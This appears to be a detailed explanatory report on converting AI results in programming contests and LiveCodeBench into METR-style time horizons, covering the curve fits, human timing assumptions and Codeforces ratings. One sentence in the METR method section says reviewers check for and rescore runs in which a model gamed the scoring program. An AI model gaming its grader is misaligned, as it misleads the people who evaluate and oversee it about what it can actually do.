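# Time horizon trends for AI in competitive programming contests

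## Programming contests and the time horizon measure

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve exactly specified problems under a time limit, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests. AI developers also evaluate their models on these contests and report the results as scores, ratings and medals. A time horizon instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software and research tasks.

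A model that solves contest problems that take strong programmers an hour may not have a one-hour time horizon in the sense that METR uses for engineering work, even though every contest is timed and the results look easy to put on the same scale. Whether it does depends partly on whose times are used and how to count the people who never finish, and partly on whether an hour of contest work draws on the same ability as an hour of engineering.

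### From the statement to the hidden tests

A typical small problem gives a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, which may include negatives, and a target S. The program has two seconds to print how many unbroken stretches of the list add up to S. In the sample provided with the problem, the list is 3, 1, −1, 2 and the target is 3. The answer is 2, because "3" and "3, 1, −1" both add up to 3.

The obvious program tries every starting point with every end point, which on the longest lists means about 20 billion stretches, far too many to check in two seconds. The contestant has to notice that a stretch adds up to S exactly when the running total at its end exceeds the running total just before its start by S. A program that counts how often each running total has occurred can then finish in a single pass.

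The contestant submits the program and the judge runs it on hidden tests, which the problem setters wrote to catch plausible mistakes. One test might consist of 200,000 zeros with a target of zero. Its answer, 20,000,100,000, is too large for the 32-bit integers that many programmers use by habit. In most contests, one wrong answer or one run past the time limit fails the whole submission, though some give partial credit for subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem with smaller inputs. A practised contestant can solve this example in a few minutes. Problems in a world final have the same form, and the finished program is often still short, but the key observation may take hours to find.

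| Format | Who competes | Time and problems | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces round | Individuals, online | About two hours, usually five to eight problems | Points per solved problem, usually fewer for late or repeated attempts |
| AtCoder algorithm contest | Individuals, online | Usually 100 minutes to three hours | Points per solved problem, with time as tie-breaker |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School pupils, each working alone | Two days of five hours, three problems a day | Up to 100 points a problem, by subtask |
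| ICPC World Finals | University teams of three people with one computer | Five hours, usually ten to thirteen problems | Number of problems solved, then time with penalties |
| LeetCode interview problem | Job applicants, mostly practising alone | No fixed limit; an interview slot is typically under an hour | Pass or fail on hidden tests |

All of these are algorithm contests or practice for something similar. AtCoder, a Japanese site, also runs heuristic contests, in which contestants work for hours or days on an open-ended optimisation problem and the score depends on how good the solution is.

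Contest standings show when a contestant submitted an accepted solution, but not how long they worked on it, because contestants choose their own order and can leave a problem and come back to it later. An ICPC team of three spends up to fifteen person-hours in a five-hour final, though only one member can type at a time. If nobody solves a problem, its solving time is censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than the contest allowed.

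The length of a contest is also not the length of a task, so a gold medal for five hours of contest work is not evidence of a five-hour horizon. The FAQ on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with METR's current estimates, defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An IOI day is therefore three tasks, with an average of 100 minutes available for each, and an ICPC final is about a dozen.

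### How METR computes a 50% time horizon

METR first times professionals, whom it pays to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the model will get. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow success from dominating it. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and counted about four attempts on a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

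Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. METR then launches six independent runs on every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

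The last step fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and h is its 50% time horizon. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), fall by the slope β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

Suppose a model succeeds in four of six runs on a 30-minute task and in two of six runs on a two-hour task. The odds of success are 2 to 1 on the first task and 1 to 2 on the second, so the log-odds fall by 1.39, from 0.69 to −0.69. Going from 30 minutes to two hours takes two doublings, so β is about 0.69. The curve crosses one half midway between the two tasks on the logarithmic scale, so h is 60 minutes. The odds halve each time the task length doubles, so on a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, a success rate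 of 20%. The model reaches 80% on 15-minute tasks, a quarter of h. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reports a similar gap in real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The real fit uses the whole suite and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. It averages over tasks that differ a good deal at the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR quotes a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

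The formula also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where extra human time made tasks hardly any harder for the models. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Many interview problems and the opening problems of an online round take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody can tell from METR's tasks alone whether contest problems have the same flat stretch, but if they do, a horizon in that range would be a poor guide to ability.

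### The tasks, and the people whose time counts

METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software tasks with human timings, supplied 97 of them, from one minute to 30 hours long. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 itself, single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, so that it could also measure models from before 2023. The examples that Kwa and colleagues give convey the range:

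- In three seconds, a person picks the shell script out of four file names.
- In 56 minutes, a person writes a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files.
- In eight hours, a person speeds up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, with a thirtyfold gain as the aim.

In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite as *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

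The reference solvers, the people whose working time defines task length, are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and expects that someone who already knew the project would be faster. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The same work can therefore be a one-hour task or a task of a day or more, depending on who does it, even among competent engineers. The range of skill in programming contests is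 wider still, from job applicants to grandmasters (one of the top ranks on Codeforces, a site that rates its contestants much as chess does).

The time horizon measure also leaves out failed human attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but only the 286 successful ones count toward task length. One alternative is success-adjusted time, the time per attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt takes an hour and half of them succeed, the expected time spent until someone succeeds is two hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR defended leaving failures out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but accepted that counting them would increase task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the LessWrong forum, estimates the effect on models'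 horizons at 28 to 47%. That correction is modest for engineering tasks, but the adjustment would multiply the length of a contest problem by fifty if only one finalist in fifty solved it.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that launched the measure, argues that AI agents seem to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skill for single steps. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, but still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore preferred time to other measures of difficulty. By timing people who already have the relevant expertise, it wanted to factor that expertise out and get at something closer to the number of actions a task requires.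 Rein called this idea "mushy" and did not claim that the measure fully captures it.

Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, argued that people who can solve a separable differential equation may need no more time to do so than people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need for a multiplication. A scale based on how long successful people take can therefore give similar ratings to tasks of very different difficulty. Rein agreed in part. At least one task in METR's own suite, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long chain of actions. Contest problems usually do too, so the objection applies directly to them. An hour on a contest problem may go into one idea and forty lines of code, while an hour on the data-conversion task goes into reading files, guessing a rule, testing it and correcting it.

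### The engineering horizons and their doubling times

The series that the contest results have to match, or fail to match, is the following one, from METR in January 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
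| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Changes in a time horizon series come partly from changes in the task suite. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes on the older set of tasks and 55% longer on the new set, while the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter on the new set.

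On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation term of its fits, which discourages extreme values in the fitted parameters. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours in the January table. The change is small relative to the width of the intervals, but figures from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

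By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the benchmark was nearly saturated, that it has few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A value in that range shows that a model completes most of METR's tasks, but it can't be used to rank two such models.

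METR responded by building longer tasks. Its report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an updated chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks of about a human working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. These figures are second-hand and come without intervals, so the January table remains the better reference for the 2025 contest results. METR also tested models on work that no program can grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models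 and found none of them useful. Contest problems, by contrast, have hidden tests that grade every answer within seconds.

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best available horizon doubles. METR estimates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. On the January data, METR gives about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2019 uses values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the older suite, because METR did not rerun those models. The estimate since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, and the older suite gave 165 days for the same period. The table shows a similar rate, with the horizon growing by a factor of 5.3 in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, or one doubling about every 113 days. A comparison between a contest trend and "the METR trend" should state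 the starting year, because moving it from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time.

Doubling times are nonetheless much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. If a different set of reference solvers took half as long on every task, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern when he included the uncertainty in the human times in METR's analysis. An error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. METR likewise treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than the horizon of any one model.

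This protection fails when the error grows or shrinks with task length. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this because METR has not released the necessary data. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Contests have this bias by design, because only the strongest contestants solve the hardest problems, and they are also the fastest. Any conversion that takes its times from whoever succeeded will therefore use stronger reference solvers for harder problems.

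## Task lengths inferred from LiveCodeBench scores

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) contains the main published conversion of contest-type problems into time horizons. The study covers nine benchmarks, on subjects ranging from mathematics contests to self-driving cars. For most of them, METR took published scores, estimated how long the tasks take people, and fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as for its engineering tasks. For competitive programming it used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated problems from contest and interview-practice sites. All the human times for these problems come from one person, so at least the reference solver is the same from the easiest problems to the hardest.

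### The problems and the scores

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which records the date of every problem so that anyone can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. Training data often include older contest problems, which makes a model look better than it is. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September.

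The problems are easy by contest standards. Of the 511 in the first edition, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and nine from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues used only AtCoder's beginner rounds, left out the hardest problems even of those, and took the few Codeforces problems from the site's two lowest divisions. They chose this range because the models of the time failed almost everything harder, which left nothing to compare. A high score therefore says little about olympiad problems. (LiveCodeBench Pro is a separate benchmark, despite its name.)

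Each problem has an easy, medium or hard label. LeetCode problems keep the site's own label, while AtCoder problems get theirs from the site's numeric difficulty rating: below 200 is easy, 200 to 399 is medium, and 400 to 500 is hard.

A model reads each problem statement and writes a program that must pass every hidden test, about 17 per problem on average. The model can't run its program and correct it first, although people practising on LeetCode can, as can the models that METR tests on engineering tasks. When Jain and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the error message or the failed test and let it repair its program, its score on medium problems rose from 24.5% to 36.9%. A horizon computed from the ordinary scores therefore compares a person who gets feedback with a model that doesn't.

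### From three scores to a horizon

METR's original method needs successes and failures on individual tasks, but published results usually give only one percentage for each difficulty band. The July study therefore treats each band as a range of task lengths. Thomas Kwa of METR assigned 8 minutes to easy problems, 20 to medium and 40 to hard, roughly the median times LeetCode problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. He then spread each band log-uniformly from half to twice its central value, so every doubling of length within the band holds the same share of the problems. For example, half the easy problems are assumed to take 4 to 8 minutes and the other half 8 to 16.

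Given a horizon h and a slope β, the curve gives a success probability at every task length. Averaging these probabilities over a band gives the band's predicted score. METR searched for the h and β that make the three observed scores most likely (a maximum likelihood fit), using problems from November 2024 to May 2025.

The following example uses invented scores for a single model. The last two rows give the scores that two different fits would predict.

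| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed task length | 4 to 16 minutes | 10 to 40 minutes | 20 to 80 minutes |
| Central value | 8 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Invented score | 95% | 75% | 35% |
| Log-odds of success | 2.94 | 1.10 | −0.62 |
| Band fit (β = 1.85, h = 31 minutes) | 96% | 72% | 37% |
| Average-only fit (β = 0.6, h = 49 minutes) | 82% | 68% | 54% |

The central values are enough for a rough estimate of the horizon. From 8 to 40 minutes, which is 2.32 doublings, the log-odds fall by 3.56, or about 1.5 per doubling. The horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero, and it lies between the medium and hard bands. The log-odds fall by 1.72 from 20 to 40 minutes and have to fall by 1.10 to reach zero, so the horizon is 0.64 of a doubling above 20 minutes, or 31 minutes.

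The full fit, with equal numbers of problems in the three bands, also gives 31 minutes, but a steeper slope of about 1.85. Each band mixes shorter and longer problems, and averaging over them flattens the curve, so the underlying curve must be steeper than the one drawn through the central values to produce the same three scores.

Fitting two unknowns to three scores leaves only one spare number to check whether the S-shape is right, and none to check the values of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, which are assumed.

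### The fallback when only the average is known

Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. In those cases, METR sets β to 0.6, roughly its average on the engineering tasks, and finds the h at which the predicted average equals the actual score. The model in the example solves 68% of the problems overall, which gives a horizon of about 49 minutes with β at 0.6. This is more than 1.5 times the horizon from the band fit. The predicted band scores in the last row of the table are clearly wrong, but someone who had only the average couldn't tell.

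The error also grows as models improve. A second invented model scores 99%, 93% and 72%, an average of 88%. The band fit gives it a horizon of about 62 minutes, twice that of the first model. The fallback gives about 220 minutes, four and a half times its estimate for the first, because with a gentle slope a model needs a much longer horizon before its average gets close to 100%. If the two models had come out six months apart, the band fit would give a doubling time of six months, and the fallback would give less than three months.

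METR ran this comparison on the real LiveCodeBench data and found the same kind of error. The fallback made the trend too steep. It also gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, a much longer horizon because its overall scores were high, although its band scores supported only a somewhat longer one. The fallback did well on METR's own engineering tasks because 0.6 is the right slope there. Its estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two. Using the engineering slope to convert a LiveCodeBench average into minutes is therefore likely to give too long a horizon and too short a doubling time.

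### METR's results

According to the study's summary, software and reasoning benchmarks have horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which double every two to six months. These benchmarks include LiveCodeBench, two sets of mathematics contest problems (MATH and a mock version of the American AIME exam), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and METR's engineering tasks, which have horizons of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. The study's conclusion gives the lower end of the range as 30 minutes instead of 50.

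METR shows LiveCodeBench's own horizons and doubling time only in charts. The range of doubling times for the group is a loose substitute, because a horizon grows 64-fold in a year if it doubles every two months but only fourfold if it doubles every six. METR also warns that the result for any single benchmark is fairly noisy.

The agreement between contest problems and the rest of the group means more because METR's method gave quite different results in other domains. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year.

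The method only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for models, so METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 relating success to task length. LiveCodeBench met this standard, while some other benchmarks did not. Its assumed task times were strongly related to success, and the slope was about the same for weak and strong models. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, video length had little to do with whether models answered correctly. On the science questions, the relation between time and success weakened as scores approached the top.

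### Why the slope is so steep

The slope on LiveCodeBench is much steeper than on METR's engineering tasks. According to a footnote in the study, if the true slopes were equal, hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones, whereas Kwa's times assume a ratio of five. With easy problems at 8 minutes, hard ones would take more than five hours, which is longer than the contests they come from, and METR considers that unlikely.

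The footnote can also be used to estimate the contest slope. If success falls as much over a fivefold increase in contest time (2.3 doublings) as over a 40-fold increase in engineering time (5.3 doublings) at a slope of 0.6, the contest slope is about 1.4. Each doubling of length then multiplies the odds of failure by four on contest problems, compared with 1.8 on the engineering tasks.

A larger data set, from *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covers 66 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Pooled across models, the solve rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. The rough calculation with Kwa's central times gives a slope of about 1.3. Pooling strong and weak models flattens the curve, so the slope for a typical individual model should be somewhat higher.

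METR suspects that hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than being longer. Daniel Filan's objection to measuring difficulty by time applies here. A hard problem may need a rarer trick than an easy one but only a few more lines of code, so the time successful solvers take understates how much harder it is.

The way the problems were labeled probably adds to the effect. METR's engineering tasks have individual times, and tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for models, which flattens the curve. LiveCodeBench problems were already sorted by difficulty, and Kwa later assigned a time to each category. The fit therefore shows that models do worse on problems the sites consider harder. It is much weaker evidence that they do worse on problems that take people longer, because no LiveCodeBench problem in the study has a measured time.

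Failed human attempts could also account for part of the gap. If Kwa had solved every easy and medium problem he tried but only half the hard ones, the success-adjusted time of a hard problem would be 80 minutes instead of 40, and the rough slope in the invented example would drop from 1.5 to 1.1. He would have had to fail on seven out of eight hard problems to reach a ratio of 40. METR does not adjust the times of its engineering tasks for failures, so adjusting only the contest times would make the two slopes less comparable.

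The figure of 40 is approximate because the engineering slope isn't constant. All of Kwa's easy band and most of his medium band lie in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Over those lengths, the contest and engineering slopes differ even more than the averages of 1.4 and 0.6 suggest, and no ratio of times can reliably make the two slopes match.

Because the slope is steeper for contest problems, the same horizon describes different abilities in the two domains. With a 30-minute horizon and a slope of 1.4, a model solves 90% of 10-minute problems and 10% of 90-minute problems. With the same horizon and a slope of 0.6, it reaches 90% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes, but it still completes 10% of tasks that take just over six hours.

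### How much weight the minutes can bear

Kwa's times are the weakest part of the estimate. They are one person's recollections of interview practice, and METR calls them a rule of thumb in which it is "not particularly confident". For the MATH benchmark, Kwa built a simple app, timed himself on 28 problems, got 24 right, and lengthened the times to account for his failures. For the mock AIME, he estimated success rates that fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the last question is counted as ten times the time a successful solver needs. The LiveCodeBench times have no such adjustment. In the invented example, adjusting for a 50% success rate on hard problems would by itself raise the horizon from 31 minutes to about 49.

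It is also unclear how well LeetCode times fit problems from other sites. In the first edition, AtCoder supplied 77 of the 123 hard problems and LeetCode 43. The two sites rate problems for different audiences, and the study does not show that an AtCoder beginner-round problem rated 400 to 500 takes the same 40 minutes as a LeetCode problem labelled "hard".

METR adds that the times may be wrong if newer editions contain more problems from Codeforces, which are much harder. Meng and colleagues attribute 453 of their 1,055 problems to Codeforces, the other 602 to AtCoder, and none to LeetCode. But the first edition had 235 LeetCode problems and only nine from Codeforces, so most of the 453 are probably mislabeled LeetCode problems. If so, METR's concern does not apply.

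Contest sites record when people submit correct solutions, which could partly provide better times. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) used such records to check an automatic classifier that estimates how long a task would take an experienced person. On 1,000 randomly chosen Codeforces problems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The five fastest people in an online contest are a very different reference solver from a job applicant, so their times could not simply replace Kwa's. They could still show whether hard problems take five times as long as easy ones or some other multiple, which matters more for the doubling time than the absolute times do.

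The series of models is also short, and it begins with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024. METR notes that the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better, but its scores are missing. A starting point that is too low makes growth look too fast. Suppose the horizon appeared to double three times over the following year, or once every four months. If the best model at the start actually had twice Haiku's horizon, the horizon would have doubled only twice, or once every six months.

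Finally, the longest problem in Kwa's bands takes 80 minutes. Any longer horizon is extrapolated from problems that the model mostly solves, and METR acknowledges that many horizons in the study are extrapolated this way. Its doubling times depend less on extrapolation, because METR measures them only where the trend line lies between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the benchmark's task lengths. For three equal bands with Kwa's times, that range is about 4 to 75 minutes.

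*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also fits METR-style horizons, using results from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. It finds the horizons useful for ranking models but treats them as summaries specific to that benchmark. The horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. The same limits apply to LiveCodeBench, where the human baseline rests on less evidence than the fit suggests.

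### Scores in 2026 and attempts to update the trend

By 2026 the benchmark had become too easy to separate the best models. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, marks it as archived in *LiveCodeBench* (2026) because scores have levelled off. On 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, and the next 40 or so models were all within seven percentage points of it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 83.91%, slightly above the 83.67% of Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later. Yet on METR's engineering tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is more than two and a half times that of o3.

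These scores now provide little information about time horizons. With Kwa's times, equal bands and a slope between 1.4 and 1.85, o3's score corresponds to a horizon of 50 to 60 minutes and Claude Fable 5.1's to one of 70 to 85 minutes, which would be a rise of about 40% in 17 months. With METR's fallback slope of 0.6, the score of 90.52% would give a horizon of about five hours. The scores alone aren't enough to choose between 70 minutes and five hours, because the two curves would differ almost only on problems longer than any in the benchmark. Some of the remaining failures may also be unrelated to length. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues generated replacements with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and a flawed test can reject a correct program.

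Scores can differ as much between test runs as between generations of models. In 2025 Vals AI ranked o4-mini first, with about two-thirds of all problems and a third of the hard ones correct. The 2026 page lists the same model at 82.21%, which raises its inferred task length from about 30 minutes to roughly 50, although the model did not change. Scores reported by developers can be higher still. DeepSeek reported 93.5% for its V4 Pro in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *LiveCodeBench*, a list of published scores, while Vals AI has 87.48% for a model that it lists as DeepSeek V4. Combining scores from different sources could easily produce a false doubling in the trend.

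METR's page of current horizon estimates still refers to the cross-domain result from 2025. The closest thing to a new fit of the LiveCodeBench data is by Meng and colleagues, who estimated how ability relates to difficulty but did not convert anything into minutes. To test whether newer models have improved equally on all problems, they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used it to predict the results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, did better on hard problems than predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds. That is enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

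If that is right, the slope is somewhat gentler in newer models and not quite as constant as METR found. The effect on the horizon is small. At a slope of 1.4, an extra 0.40 in log-odds equals 0.29 of a doubling, which would lengthen a horizon in the hard band by about a fifth. The estimate also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the advantage falls from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias, and when Meng and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, the interval included zero.

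## Task lengths inferred from Codeforces ratings

LiveCodeBench no longer separates the strongest models because they solve nearly all of its problems. Codeforces has much harder problems, including some that the best contestants in the world leave unsolved, as well as beginners' exercises. It rates problems and contestants on the same numerical scale, and AI developers often report where their models would fall on it. The ratings reflect who can solve which problems but don't measure how long solving them takes, so converting ratings to task lengths requires timing data from another source.

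### How the scale works

A contestant's rating rises or falls after each round, depending on how well they placed against the other participants. Each problem has a rating too. For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d, the probability that the contestant solves the problem during the contest is:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When r and d are equal, the probability is one half. Every 400 points of difference change the odds tenfold, so a contestant rated 2400 should solve about 91% of problems rated 2000 and about 9% of those rated 2800.

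The problem ratings come from contest results. If ten contestants rated 2000 take part and five of them solve a problem, its rating is 2000. If nine solve it, the odds of success are 9 to 1, so its rating is 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 382 points lower, or 1618.

In this calculation, a contestant who never started a problem counts the same as one who worked on it for an hour and failed. Most contestants start with the easiest problems, so the last ones in a round get higher ratings than they would if everyone had started with them. A problem's rating therefore partly reflects how little time contestants had left, even though it doesn't measure time.

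### Why a model rated 2700 may not solve half of the problems rated 2700

Nearly all published model ratings are performance ratings. The developer runs the model on past contests, compares its results with the human contestants', and computes the rating that best explains the model's results. Live results are rare because Codeforces has rules against AI-generated solutions and removes accounts it suspects of using them.

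A performance rating of 2700 would mean success on half of the problems rated 2700 if a contestant's place depended only on which problems they solved. But Codeforces also awards fewer points for a problem the later a contestant solves it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, give an idea of how much this matters. They entered GrandCode, a system of several cooperating models, in three live rounds in March 2026. For each round they calculated one score from the times when the solutions were ready and another for a single account that held back all its solutions until most people had nearly finished. The second score was 9 to 18% lower.

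Suppose the people who solve exactly four of a round's six problems have ratings between 1900 and 2400. A model that solves the same four in ten minutes finishes ahead of all of them and gets a performance rating near 2400, even though it might fail every problem rated 2400. A simulated contest has no real submission times, so how much a model's speed raises its published rating depends on the times the developer assumes.

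Extra attempts also raise a rating. OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests allowed ten submissions, according to a description by OpenAI that sberens quoted on Codeforces. If each submission has an independent 20% chance of success, ten of them raise the chance to 89%. By the formula, that increase corresponds to about 610 rating points. The real gain is smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again. People can resubmit too, but looking for the mistake takes time away from other problems, whereas a developer can run a model on every problem at once. Li and colleagues point out that the formal penalty for a repeated attempt is small compared with the reward for an early solution.

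Li and colleagues also tested how much the judge's feedback helps, using 50 Codeforces problems. They submitted programs that had passed their own system's tests. The judge accepted solutions to 42 problems when the system used a basic set of tests, and 48 when it used tests designed to expose mistakes. The system solved the last two problems after learning from its rejected submissions.

Performance ratings can also understate what a model does on hard problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, classes problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. In the main results, where each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high got a rating of 2116 but solved 53.5% of the medium problems, along with 83.1% of the easy ones.

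These scores do not fit the model's rating of 2116. It failed easy problems that a person with that rating would almost never fail, and solved more medium ones than expected. If the easy problems were spread evenly between 800 and 2000 and the medium ones between 2000 and 3000, a contestant rated 2116 should solve about 94% of the easy problems and 19% of the medium ones. The easy results on their own would correspond to a rating of about 1860, and the medium results to about 2540. The even spread is an assumption, but the medium score would fit a rating of 2116 only if those problems clustered close to 2000.

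One reason is that models are less consistent than people across types of problem, so a single rating describes their ability much less well. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high above 2400, the threshold for grandmaster, on combinatorics and two other topics, but around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge.

### The published ratings and their test conditions

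The ratings from 2024 and 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. In September 2024, OpenAI published ratings for GPT-4o and for a version of o1 that it had tuned for the IOI, and in December it published o3's rating. CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, uses a bot to submit each program directly to Codeforces, so that faulty programs can't pass because of weak substitute tests.

The 2026 ratings are above 3000, a level very few people reach. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the test behind Gemini 3 Deep Think's result, which used 222 problems rated above 1500 from contests held between April and October 2025 and gave the model a single attempt at each. A single attempt is stricter than the ten submissions OpenAI allowed, but the test left out most of the easy problems, on which models like o4-mini-high lose points that a strong human competitor would not. dhuamanilu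 (2026), who posted the resulting rating on Codeforces, added that the model had no tools, so it could not run its programs before submitting them.

DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro compares that model with two competitors. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new family. Build Fast with AI, a commercial blog, repeats the rating that DeepSeek reports for V4.1 Flash. AnotherWrapper (2026), a model comparison site, still listed that rating as the highest on 1 December 2026, but its list is far from complete, since the next entry is Qwen3 14B, a small model from 2025.

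| Model | Rating | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| o1, tuned for the IOI | 1807 | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| o3 | 2727 | OpenAI, December 2024 |
| o1-mini | 1578 | CodeElo, January 2025 |
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 |
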